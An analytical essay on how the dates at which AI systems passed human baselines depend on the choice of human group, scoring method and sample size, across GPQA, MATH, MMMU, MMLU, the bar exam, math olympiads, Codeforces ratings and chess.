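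The choice between the two baselines no longer matters for frontier models, but it still matters for smaller and older ones. Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's final list, 96 score above OpenAI's recruits (69.7%) and 65 score above the specialist validators (81.2%). Whether the 31 models in between "beat PhD experts" depends on which group is the baseline.

### Specialists outside their own science

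*Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* objects to calling a score above 69.7% superhuman. A biologist has no particular reason to do well on physics questions, just as an expert in Python programming might do badly on questions about Java. If OpenAI's recruits answered questions from all three sciences, their score combines a specialist's performance in one subject with an amateur's in the other two.

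The blog post estimates how accurately people answer questions outside their own science. If a third of the questions are in each person's own science, and they get all of those right, those questions account for 33.3 of the 69.7 points. The other 36.4 points come from the remaining two-thirds of the questions, which implies an accuracy of about 55% on them.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with the original validators' results. People with PhD-level training in other fields scored 34% on the wider set with web access, and 21.9% on Diamond. If equal numbers of biologists, chemists and physicists each answered all of Diamond, with 81% accuracy in their own science and 34% elsewhere, they would score about 50% overall. Even with perfect accuracy in their own science, they would reach only 56%. The recruits' 69.7% is far above both figures, which suggests that most of them were answering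 questions in or near their own field.

This is only an inference, because OpenAI said in its announcement that the recruits had PhDs but not who answered which questions. The objection doesn't apply to the specialist validators' figures of 65%, 74% and 81.2%, because those validators worked in the right field. But even specialists matched by field can lack the expertise for a particular question. Recchia and colleagues hired 20 specialists, 17 of whom had completed a PhD in a relevant field, to check solutions to the Diamond questions, and had to reassign questions when a checker reported lacking the necessary expertise.

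If the objection is right, true specialists would score higher than 69.7% on Diamond. The best available figure for them would then be the validators' 81.2%, which is inflated by the way the questions were selected, and the crossing would move from September to December 2024. It would move much later only if specialists got nearly every question right. The blog post suggests that three experts working together, one from each science, should score 100%, but this is a baseline for a team.

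The scores for the separate sciences raise a harder question about the September date. OpenAI's majority-vote score in each science must correspond to a whole number of correct answers, and the scores fit a subset of 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions. The models scored as follows on single attempts.

| Science | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
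| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| All of Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

o1 scored higher than the recruits on Diamond overall because of its physics results. On the chemistry and biology questions combined, it scored about 65%, below the recruits' overall 69.7%. Chemistry may well be the hardest part of Diamond for people too, in which case o1 could also have beaten the chemists. OpenAI's announcement gives no human scores by science, so it shows that o1 passed the recruits' average across Diamond in September 2024, but not whether it passed them in chemistry or biology individually. Biology has only 19 questions, so a single answer changes the score by more than five points.

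### Figures quoted for the wrong questions

Human scores on GPQA are often quoted without the details needed to interpret them. Artificial Analysis describes Diamond as the 198 hardest questions, "where PhD experts achieve 65% accuracy but skilled non-experts only reach 34%", but those scores come from the wider set of questions. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% is 31 points above the experts' 65%, but 15 points above the specialist validators' score on Diamond itself.

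In *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI paper, Wang, Lin and colleagues write that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023, "below the expert baseline of 70%", and credit both numbers to the original GPQA paper. The 70% is almost certainly a rounding of the 69.7% that OpenAI's own recruits scored. The chemistry blogger looked for the widely quoted 69.7% in the original paper and could not find it. The misattribution makes OpenAI's thinly documented measurement look like the benchmark's own baseline and dates that measurement about a year too early.

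*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* misdescribes the specialists' 74% as their accuracy after discounting questions they found to be flawed. The figure discounts mistakes the specialists identified in their own answers, so the paper's description makes human error look like evidence of bad questions. In its account of Diamond, the paper also cites GPT-4's original 39%, while Epoch AI's own runs on Diamond give 36%.

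None of these errors moves the crossing date by more than a few months, because AI scores on GPQA rose so quickly.

### MATH

Each human baseline for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, is one person's score on 20 problems drawn at random from the test set. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reports these scores for university students. One student who did not like mathematics solved 8 of the 20 problems (40%), and another who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%). The paper presents the scores as a rough comparison.

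The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has since used the two students' scores as its "skilled generalist" and "top performer" baselines for the hardest of MATH's difficulty levels, though it notes that the scores cover all levels. Both students would presumably have scored lower on the hardest problems alone.

AI passed the weaker student between March 2021 and the end of 2023. In March 2021 the test's creators wrote that 40% would be an impressive score for a machine, and Recchia and colleagues cite a 2023 model that solved 78% of the problems. On single attempts, o1 passed the medallist in September 2024 with 94.8%, while o1-preview, at 85.5%, did not. AI therefore passed the medallist between nine months and three and a half years after it passed the weaker student.

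Twenty problems are too few to determine either date. A confidence interval suited to small samples runs from about 22% to 61% for the first student and from about 70% to 97% for the medallist. The 2023 model had already passed the lower end of the medallist's range, and o1 had not reached the upper end in September 2024.

If the medallist had solved one more problem, the baseline would have been 95%, and o1 would have missed it by 0.2 percentage points instead of passing it. The medallist's two mistakes were both small arithmetic slips, so a higher score is easy to imagine. The creators regarded 100% as the theoretical score of an expert with enough time, but a single error in the answer key would keep even a perfect solver from reaching it.

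Each baseline is also the score of only one student. A second student who dislikes mathematics might have scored 20% or 60%. Olympiad gold medallists probably differ less on problems like these, so the upper baseline is more meaningful.

### MMMU

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests whether AI systems can answer college-level questions that come with images such as charts, diagrams and chemical structures. It contains about 11,500 questions across 30 subjects. GPQA gives single averages for its human results, but MMMU reports the weakest, middle and best results among its human experts, so a writer can choose which end of that range to call "human".

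GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, scored 55.7% in 2023. GPT-4o scored 69.1% in 2024, and o1 scored 78.2% that September. OpenAI called o1 the first model to be "competitive with human experts" on the benchmark. But *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images, puts human experts at about 90% and describes GPT-4o as approaching that level without matching it. By that figure, o1 was about 12 points below human experts when OpenAI called it competitive.

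The two descriptions agree if OpenAI's refers to the lower part of the human range and the survey's refers to the top. In that case, AI reached the level of the weakest experts in September 2024 and passed the best ones later. OpenAI's phrase would be accurate for the earlier date, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI had already passed the best experts.

*MMMU-Pro* (2024), which presents a stricter version of MMMU, reports that models could answer some of the benchmark's questions without seeing the images. For some questions the text was enough, and for others the models found clues in the answer options even though a person would have needed the picture. A model can therefore reach a human baseline on MMMU before it reads images as well as those people do, so the recorded crossing date may be too early whichever of the three human results one uses.

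## Exam percentiles and the people who sit the exam

The human baselines for GPQA, MATH and MMMU required finding people to take the tests. A developer can skip that work by giving an AI system an exam that thousands of people already sit and reporting its percentile, the share of test-takers who scored lower. The human sample is large, but nobody chose it to represent a particular population. People sit a professional exam because they have studied for it or because they failed it last time, and the mix changes from one sitting to the next.

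### From a score to a percentile

If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the percentile of a score x is

P = Φ((x − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

Suppose a system scores 70 on an exam. The people who sat it in winter averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 10, so the system is one standard deviation above their average, at the 84th percentile. The summer group averaged 72, with a standard deviation of 8, so the same score is at the 40th percentile. If the best AI score rises by six points a year, AI passes the median winter candidate two years before the median summer one.

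Leaving out the people who failed has a similar effect. If a share c of the group failed, a passing score at percentile P in the whole group falls to (P − c) / (1 − c) among those who passed. With a pass mark of 65, about 69% of the winter group fail, and the system falls from the 84th percentile to the 49th.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The Uniform Bar Exam, the version used, has 400 points: 200 for multiple-choice questions, 120 for six essays and 80 for two practical writing tasks. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports 157, 84 and 56 points on the three parts, or 297 in all, while OpenAI reported 298. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273, so either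 score would pass in all of them.

The percentile is much harder to establish. The exam's organiser publishes no percentiles for the total score, and OpenAI cited no source for its own. Martínez (2023), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for a source and found nothing closer than a footnote in the draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentions a chart "from a recent exam administration". The best-known public charts come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

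The February sitting is unusual because most of its candidates failed the exam in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?* gives recent Illinois pass rates of 43% for February and 68% for July. Martínez therefore compared the same score with a series of stricter reference populations. The table gives the percentiles from the later version of his paper, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*.

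| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | about 68th | 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | about 45th or 48th | about 69th | about 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois charts, which predate the state's switch to the Uniform Bar Exam but describe a similar exam. The lower two rows come from a model that excludes repeaters, who make up an estimated 23% of July candidates nationally and score about 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice part. Martínez used the official first-timer average of 143.8 on that part. Examiners scale the essays to match the multiple-choice scores, so he assumed the essay average was also 143.8,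 which gives an average total of 287.6. He assumed normal distributions, took the spread of multiple-choice scores from all July candidates, and calculated the spread of total scores from New York's pass rate and pass mark. For the last row, he removed every total below 270, the most common pass mark, and every part score below 135.

Martínez's paper gives two figures for the whole exam in that last row. The abstract and discussion put GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of those who passed, and the results section puts it at about the 45th, both just below the median. The 62nd percentile implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, so about 30% of first-timers fall below 270. The formula above then gives (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 0.46, which agrees with the results section. The 48th may be left over from the paper's first version, in which Martínez estimated the spread differently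 and put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile of first-timers.

### Three points short of the median lawyer

On the same assumptions, the median first-timer who passed scored about 301. GPT-4 scored 298, three points lower on a 400-point exam, so even a small change to the test could decide whether it "beat the median lawyer" in March 2023.

When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, worth about 158 points and almost the same as the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had found. With a bare instruction to answer the question, accuracy fell to 70.9%, or about 150 points. With worked examples in the prompt, it rose to 79.5%, or about 164 points. Adding the original essay marks to these last two scores gives totals of 290 and 304, roughly the 32nd and 55th percentiles of those who passed, so a better prompt would have moved GPT-4 from below the median to above it.

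The essay marks are less secure. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded GPT-4's answers by comparing them with "good" answers published by state bars. Martínez objects that nobody knows what scores those answers received, and that the graders had neither the official marking scheme nor the official training. Unlike bar examiners, they also did not grade blind at first. The conversion to points is also open to doubt. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, on both written parts, and its 84 and 56 points are also 70% of the points available. Official examiners instead scale written scores to the multiple-choice results, which could have produced a higher or lower total.

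If GPT-4's essays should have scored nine points lower, its result on the written part would fall, by Martínez's estimate, to the 24th percentile of first-timers and below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers. The effect on the whole exam would be smaller, since its total of 289 would still be just above the median first-timer's, though only at about the 31st percentile of those who passed.

According to VnExpress, Katz and Bommarito told reporters that they stood by the 90th percentile but would correct misunderstandings in the public debate in the final version of their paper. In that version, they argue mainly from the pass mark. They acknowledge that they could not reproduce official grading, but defend their essay marks as conservative because outside colleagues who saw samples gave equal or higher scores. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4 passed, since its essays would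 have to lose more than 20 points for it to fail. It does little to support the 90th percentile, which depends on comparing GPT-4 with the February candidates even if every essay mark is right. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the criticism for *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, the company pointed to a line in its technical report naming the outside groups that ran the exam.

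The article also shows how easily a percentile can be attributed to the wrong group of candidates. It gives the 48th and 15th percentiles as GPT-4's ranks among first-time candidates, but they are its ranks among candidates who passed.

None of these groups quite represents lawyers. Those who passed are new lawyers who have just spent months revising, and an experienced attorney who sat the exam today might well do worse. Candidates also have little reason to aim higher than a pass. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), Martínez compares them to recruits who need to run a mile in seven minutes and so never train to run it faster. Their scores may therefore understate what they could do, in which case even the percentile among those who passed overstates GPT-4's ability relative to theirs.

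The reference population also changes over time. The national multiple-choice average reached 142.4 in July 2025, more than half a point higher than a year earlier, according to ABA Journal's *Legal Education*. At GPT-4's level, a half-point rise in the average lowers the percentile by less than one point, far less than the difference between February and July.

### When AI met the stricter definitions

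No published result gives a newer model's score on the full exam with official essay grading, but later multiple-choice results come close to settling the whole-exam comparison. In March 2026, the legal software company Descrybe tested three general-purpose models on 200 official practice questions. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23. Descrybe was advertising its own product, which it says missed none, so it had no reason to inflate the other three models' scores. However, the questions have been on sale for years, and some may have been in the models' training data.

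Even the weakest of the three models got 88.5% right. A linear extrapolation from Martínez's conversions (150 points for 70.9%, 164 for 79.5%) gives it roughly 178 points. It would then need only about 123 points on the written half to reach 301, and GPT-4 would have scored 131 on that half even after losing nine points. AI therefore almost certainly passed the median successful candidate on the whole exam by March 2026, and probably much earlier.

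It is harder to date when AI passed humans on the written half alone, because GPT-4 started about 11 points below the median of those who passed and the later evidence comes from other exams. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) describes an experiment in which University of Maryland professors graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students in the spring 2025 finals. o3's grades included three A+s and an A, and the lowest was a B. An earlier model, GPT-4-turbo, would have received grades between a B+ and a D three semesters earlier. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in 2026, they found no noticeable improvement over o3. But grades on a curve have an upper limit, so they cannot show how far a model is above the best student.

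*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that AI performance on Indian law exams varied by question type, as GPT-4's did on the bar exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average of past top scorers on all four multiple-choice exams. On a written paper about legal practice and procedure, five graders gave its answers an average of 68 and the human answers 82. Their marks for the human answers ranged from 69 to 98, so with only one grader, the gap could have looked like half a point or 30 points.

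The Thai bar exam offers a cleaner comparison because examiners marked essays by eight models and 42 students without knowing which were which. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that the two best models, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 20 out of 30. The best student scored 21, the median student scored 11.5, and the usual pass mark is 15. Five of the eight models scored at or below the student median. Whether AI is said to have passed human performance on this exam therefore depends as much on the choice of model as on the choice of human.

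Law professors are a more demanding comparison. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who had written them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons between an AI answer and a colleague's, they preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. The study used tutoring questions in one subject and did not measure bar exam performance, but its result makes it hard to believe that the best AI systems of 2026 still write worse legal answers than the median new lawyer.

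| "Median lawyer" means the median of | Score needed | GPT-4's score | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time candidates, whole exam | 288 | 298 | March 2023 |
| Those who passed, multiple choice | 151 | 158 | March 2023 |
| Those who passed, whole exam | 301 | 298 | between March 2023 and March 2026 |
| Those who passed, written half | 151 | 140 | probably 2025 or 2026, from other exams |

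The first two rows share a date because the best AI score on the same exam rose from ChatGPT's 213 to GPT-4's 297. OpenAI released the two models less than four months apart. Any whole-exam baseline between those scores, including every state's pass mark, gives March 2023.

### MMLU's composite expert

Each sitting of the bar exam has one set of candidates, whereas the expert estimate for MMLU combines candidates from many different exams. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in September 2020 with two human figures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The estimate for experts was 89.8%.

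"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%, a score that nobody actually achieved. For subjects with questions from real exams, Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made an educated guess, and then they combined the results. To match the estimate in every subject, a person would have to rank with the top medical graduates in medicine, the top law graduates in law and the top candidates in dozens of other fields. Each 95th percentile also refers to a different group of people, and some groups are far more selected than others. The most capable real person would probably score well below 89.8% across all 57 subjects, while a team with one leading specialist for each subject might score above it.

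AI had passed the lower figure by the time the test came out. GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced a few months earlier, scored 43.9% in the paper that introduced MMLU, so the first crossing dates from September 2020.

In December 2023, Google called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.0%. The public could first use the model in February 2024. For that score, Gemini Ultra worked through each question 32 times. If enough attempts agreed, their most common answer counted. Otherwise, the model gave a single direct answer. With the usual method, in which a model sees five example questions and then gives one answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. That is six points below the estimate for human experts and also below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 nine months earlier.

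Models scored on one attempt per question passed the "expert" baseline of 89.8% later. OpenAI lists GPT-4o at 88.0%, o1-preview at 92.3% and the full o1 at 90.8%, so a model had passed the baseline by September 2024 at the latest. The scoring method therefore moves the date by up to nine months, and models passed the "experts" between three and a quarter and four years after they passed crowd workers.

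An error in the expert estimate could move the date further. Between GPT-4 and o1-preview, the best single-attempt score rose about six points in 18 months, so each point of baseline is worth about three months. A true figure of 86% would put the crossing in March 2023, and one of 92% would put it in September 2024 even by Google's method of scoring Gemini. An estimate built partly on guesses could easily be off by that much. (MMLU's answer key also contains errors.)

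### Mathematics exams with selected entrants

OpenAI opens its announcement of o1 with the claim that the model "places among the top 500 students in the US" on the AIME, a 15-question exam on the way to the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Students qualify for the AIME by doing well in an earlier contest. If 5,000 students sat the exam, a rank of 500 would be the 90th percentile of entrants, but only one American high school student in tens of thousands would rank that high. We can learn little about the average student from such a rank, because most students never sit the exam.

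The claim also depends on how many attempts the model gets. OpenAI gives three scores for o1 on the 2024 exams.

| How o1 answered | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 11.1 |
| Most common answer from 64 attempts | 12.5 |
| Best of 1,000 attempts, as ranked by a learned scoring function | 13.9 |

Only the last score supports OpenAI's top-500 claim. The score of 11.1 is the fairer figure because a student gets one attempt at each problem, but OpenAI does not give a rank for it.

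*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on contests as soon as the problems come out, compares single-attempt accuracy with the top 1% of human participants. Its human baselines for 2025 are 84.4% on AIME, 66.8% on HMMT (a harder tournament run by universities) and 77.0% on SMT (another university tournament). OpenAI's o1, at a medium setting, scored 81.7% on AIME and 48.3% on HMMT, below both baselines. Its o3-mini, at the high setting, scored 86.7% and 67.5%, above both. By this measure, AI passed human performance on AIME and HMMT in February 2025, when the two contests took place. Several models also scored above the human baseline on SMT, which was held in April.

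Both February crossings are narrow. Each exam has 30 problems, and *MathArena* averages four attempts at each. On HMMT, o3-mini's lead of 0.7 points is less than one correct answer in its 120 attempts. On AIME, an accuracy of about 85% on 30 problems has a 95% margin of error of roughly 13 points, which covers the scores of both o1 and o3-mini. The gap between o1 and the top 1% on HMMT is more than 18 points, so the later date is much safer for that exam.

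*MathArena* also uses human percentiles to detect whether a model was trained on old problems. If students at a given percentile score about the same on two years' exams, a model should too, after adjusting for any difference in difficulty. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicts, which suggests that their training data included the 2024 problems. Using an old exam can therefore make AI appear to pass human performance earlier than it did. o1 shows no obvious sign of having been trained on the 2024 problems, since it scored 81.7% on the 2025 exam, higher than the 74% OpenAI reported for 2024, although the two tests used different settings.

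The students who do best on AIME go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. In spring 2025, the three best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, all scored below 25% on it, while the median entrant scored 15 points out of 42, or about 36%. The same three models had beaten the top 1% of entrants on AIME. The reversal is partly because models find proofs harder than numerical answers, but *MathArena* points out that the human group had also changed, since everyone in it had already scored highly on AIME. The median entrant in one exam can be harder to beat than the top 1% in another. The models' deficit in proofs was short-lived, since Google DeepMind's system earned its certified gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July.

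## Contest ratings, ranks and medals

A percentile on an olympiad qualifier depends on who entered that year. A rating, which is a number inferred from results against other contestants, depends less on who entered, because beating a strong opponent raises it more than beating a weak one. Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, gives its users ratings similar to those used in chess, and AI companies often quote a Codeforces rating for a new model.

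### From a rating difference to an expected score

Most rating systems descend from the one Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In chess, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. On Codeforces, E is the probability that A finishes above B in a contest. If A has a rating of 1900 and B has 1500, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Ratings of 2900 and 2500 give the same E, because the formula uses only the difference. A chess rating of 1900 therefore cannot be compared with a Codeforces rating of 1900, because the opponents are different people.

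The formula also works backwards, from a result to a rating. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, give the usual equation for an AI model that takes a contest after the event:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Here m is the model's rank, the r_i are the human contestants' ratings, and r is the rating to solve for. If a model ranks tenth against 100 people all rated 1500, the equation gives r ≈ 1880. The same rank against 100 people rated 1900 gives about 2280. Coming first against the weaker group gives about 2300, which is the highest rating any model can get from that contest.

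### From a rating to a percentile

A Codeforces rating is converted to a percentile by comparing it with a list of users, normally active ones. Two forum posts on the site's ratings, *2023 Codeforces Rating Distribution* (2023) and *Codeforces rating distribution*, leave out anyone who has entered fewer than about five contests. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) puts a rating of 1600 in the top 11% of active participants, while OpenAI puts 1673 at the same point. The rating that corresponds to a given percentile can therefore differ by about 70 points between two reasonable lists of active users.

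A model's percentile depends heavily on which people are counted. OpenAI put GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile and o1-preview's 1258 at the 62nd. Suppose the list also included an equal number of beginners who tried a contest or two, did badly and never came back. If all of them had ratings below 808, GPT-4o would rise to about the 56th percentile and o1-preview to the 81st. GPT-4o would then beat the "median user" without solving any more problems. Inactive accounts may also belong to strong contestants, though, and adding retired champions would lower both percentiles slightly. Most adults have no rating because they cannot program, so if the reference population were everyone, a model would pass the median by solving almost any problem.

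Counting only higher-rated users raises the median. Codeforces reserves its hardest contests, Division 1, for users rated 1900 or higher. Interpolation from OpenAI's percentiles suggests that these are roughly the top 6% of active users and that their median rating is about 2150. The median for all active users is about 1150.

### How OpenAI estimated its models' ratings

OpenAI calculated all of its models' ratings by simulating past contests, rather than having the models compete on the site for months as a person would. Its method changed between models.

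The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a rating of 392, below the 5th percentile. OpenAI used ten recent contests of about six problems each and allowed ten attempts per problem. It simulated each contest 100 times, calculated the rating the model would settle at if it kept repeating that performance, and averaged the results. In about half of the simulations the model solved no problems, which counted as a rating of zero. If that share applied to GPT-4, its average in the other half was about 780, close to the 808 later reported for GPT-4o. Much of the apparent progress between the two models may therefore come from the change of method.

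*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes the later method. OpenAI tested o3 on 12 contests from late 2023 and 2024, all open to Division 1 users and more recent than o3's training data. The model could submit ten programs per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed every test. Codeforces also rewards speed, and a model can work on all the problems at once, so OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. It then looked for the rating that best explained o3's ranks in the 12 contests, and checked that the procedure recovered the known ratings of human contestants.

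An early version of o3 was rated 2724, at the 99.8th percentile, compared with the 2727 OpenAI had claimed when it announced the model in December 2024. The rating is for o3 combined with a large search, because the model wrote 1,162 programs for each problem and a learned scoring function chose which to submit. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, but the scoring function selected one of them and o3 got full credit. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time.

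### When AI passed each line on Codeforces

| Human baseline | Rating | First system reported above it | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median active user | about 1150 | AlphaCode 2, 85th percentile | December 2023 |
| 90th percentile | about 1700 | o1-ioi, 1807 | September 2024 |
| Median Division 1 user | about 2150 | o3, 2727 | December 2024 (released April 2025) |
| Grandmaster | 2400 | o3, 2727 | December 2024 (released April 2025) |
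| Legendary grandmaster | 3000 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 3455 | February 2026 at the latest |
| Top-ranked human | 3792 in 2026 | none with a published rating | open |

AlphaCode 2 was a specialised system from Google DeepMind that generated up to a million candidate programs per problem. If that row were limited to general-purpose chatbots, the first to qualify would be o1-preview, in September 2024. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported ratings of 1673 for o1, just short of the 90th percentile, and 1807 for o1-ioi, a version with extra training on programming contests. On the distribution that puts 1600 in the top 11%, o1 would probably have passed the 90th percentile too, but the date would be the same.

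AI went from the level of the median user to grandmaster, which only about 1% of active users reach, in a year. It went from the 90th percentile to grandmaster in three months. OpenAI's best reported rating rose by 920 points between the two announcements, so by the slope rule, a baseline error of 100 points would have moved the date by about 11 days in that period.

The gap between o3 and the best humans looks much larger in ratings than in percentiles. At the 99.8th percentile, o3 ranked among the top 200 active users, and OpenAI's paper concludes that such models "nearly match the best humans in the world". But under the Elo formula, o3's rating of 2724 gives it about one chance in 470 of finishing above the top-ranked human, who is rated 3792. Almost 1,400 points separate grandmaster from the top-ranked human, more than separate the median user from grandmaster. According to the paper's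 appendix, however, the very best people solved over 85% of the problems and remained much stronger than o3.

### How far to trust a simulated rating

When OpenAI announced o3, Codeforces user raoxj (2024) asked what its rating meant and pointed out that the company had published very little about its method. The post's title, *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, distinguishes two things a rating could describe: how a model would place against people, which OpenAI's later paper estimates, and how hard a problem the model can solve. Codeforces also rates each problem, setting the rating so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it.

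Zheng and colleagues ran five models on contests from 2025 to measure how much the details of a simulation affect ratings. When a model writes several programs for one problem, it loses points if the failures are submitted before the success. The order of submission changed one model's rating by 394 points in the worst case. The average effect was smaller, between 17 and 70 points for DeepSeek v3.1, depending on how many programs it wrote. Running the same model three times on the same eight contests produced averages up to 349 points apart. The choice of division mattered most. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, which is meant for beginners. Weak opposition limits how high a rating can go, as in the invented contest above.

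A rating from one contest is a very unreliable measure of a model's skill. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) averaged 51 contests to rate a small model that performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing. OpenAI used only 12 contests to rate o3, but the average would have to be more than 300 points too high for the grandmaster date to be wrong. For other models, the uncertainty is large enough to affect whether they pass a human baseline. Zheng and colleagues cite two published ratings for the same version of DeepSeek-R1, 2029 and 1530, which are around the 95th and 80th percentiles on OpenAI's scale. Whether the model passes the 90th-percentile line therefore depends on which rating is used.

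### The top of the list

dhuamanilu (2026), another Codeforces user, noted the highest rating in the table, 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, on the model's release in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that the company calculated the rating itself from 222 problems, counting only those above 1500 and giving the model a single attempt at each. That is stricter than the ten submissions OpenAI allowed o3. But the document does not give the formula, and hardly any problems have ratings above 3500, so a rating near that level depends on a few very hard ones.

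In a 2026 copy of the Codeforces top ten, a user called Benq is first with a rating of 3792, and a rating of 3455 would fall between sixth and seventh place. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 3455 would finish above Benq about one time in eight. The top rating was higher in a 2024 copy of the list, where tourist was first with 4009, and the same contestant would have had a one in 25 chance of finishing above him. A system rated 3900 would have been below the top-ranked human in 2024 but above the top-ranked human in 2026.

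Live contests suggest that the table's remaining row is open mainly because nobody has published a newer rating. In July 2026, an OpenAI system entered an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational for the best competitive programmers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), it solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it also won the heuristic division, where contestants seek the best approximate solution to an open-ended task. An OpenAI model had come second in that division a year earlier. One of the company's researchers said its systems could not have solved most of the algorithm problems six months before the contest.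 If so, AI first became able to beat the best humans in a live algorithm final in 2026.

The winner of one contest may not have the highest rating. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese start-up Sakana AI came first in an open AtCoder heuristic contest, ahead of 804 people. But CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) adds that the agent's results over several contests corresponded to only 66th place among active users. In earlier contests it had finished between 8th and 53rd. The OpenAI result at the finals is stronger evidence because the field was elite, the margin was wide and the system won both divisions.

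An informal test from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. The Chinese site 网易, in *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), gave three models a Division 1 problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved in a contest five days earlier. That contestant, rated 3659, submitted his solution almost 110 minutes into the contest. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in about 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in about 15 and a half, though the models had only this problem to solve, while the contestants had seven. The testers checked both programs on their own computers, mostly on small cases, and never submitted them to Codeforces. The test did not produce a rating for either model.

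### Chess and Go

Chess ratings go back far enough to show machines crossing the whole human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200 and the highest human rating ever at 2882. It dates the first machine at beginner level to 1957 and the first above every human rating to 49 years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. The 1957 date is weak because it comes from an unsourced diagram, and another unsourced diagram has a machine above 1000 by about 1950.

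The end of the span depends on what counts as beating the best human. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, nine years before Rybka's rating. Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½, a score the Elo formula would predict for a player about 60 rating points stronger, but six games are far too few to establish such a small difference. AI Impacts therefore used the date of Rybka's rating instead. The choice of record-holder does not change that date, because Rybka passed both Kasparov's 2851, the record at the time, and the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

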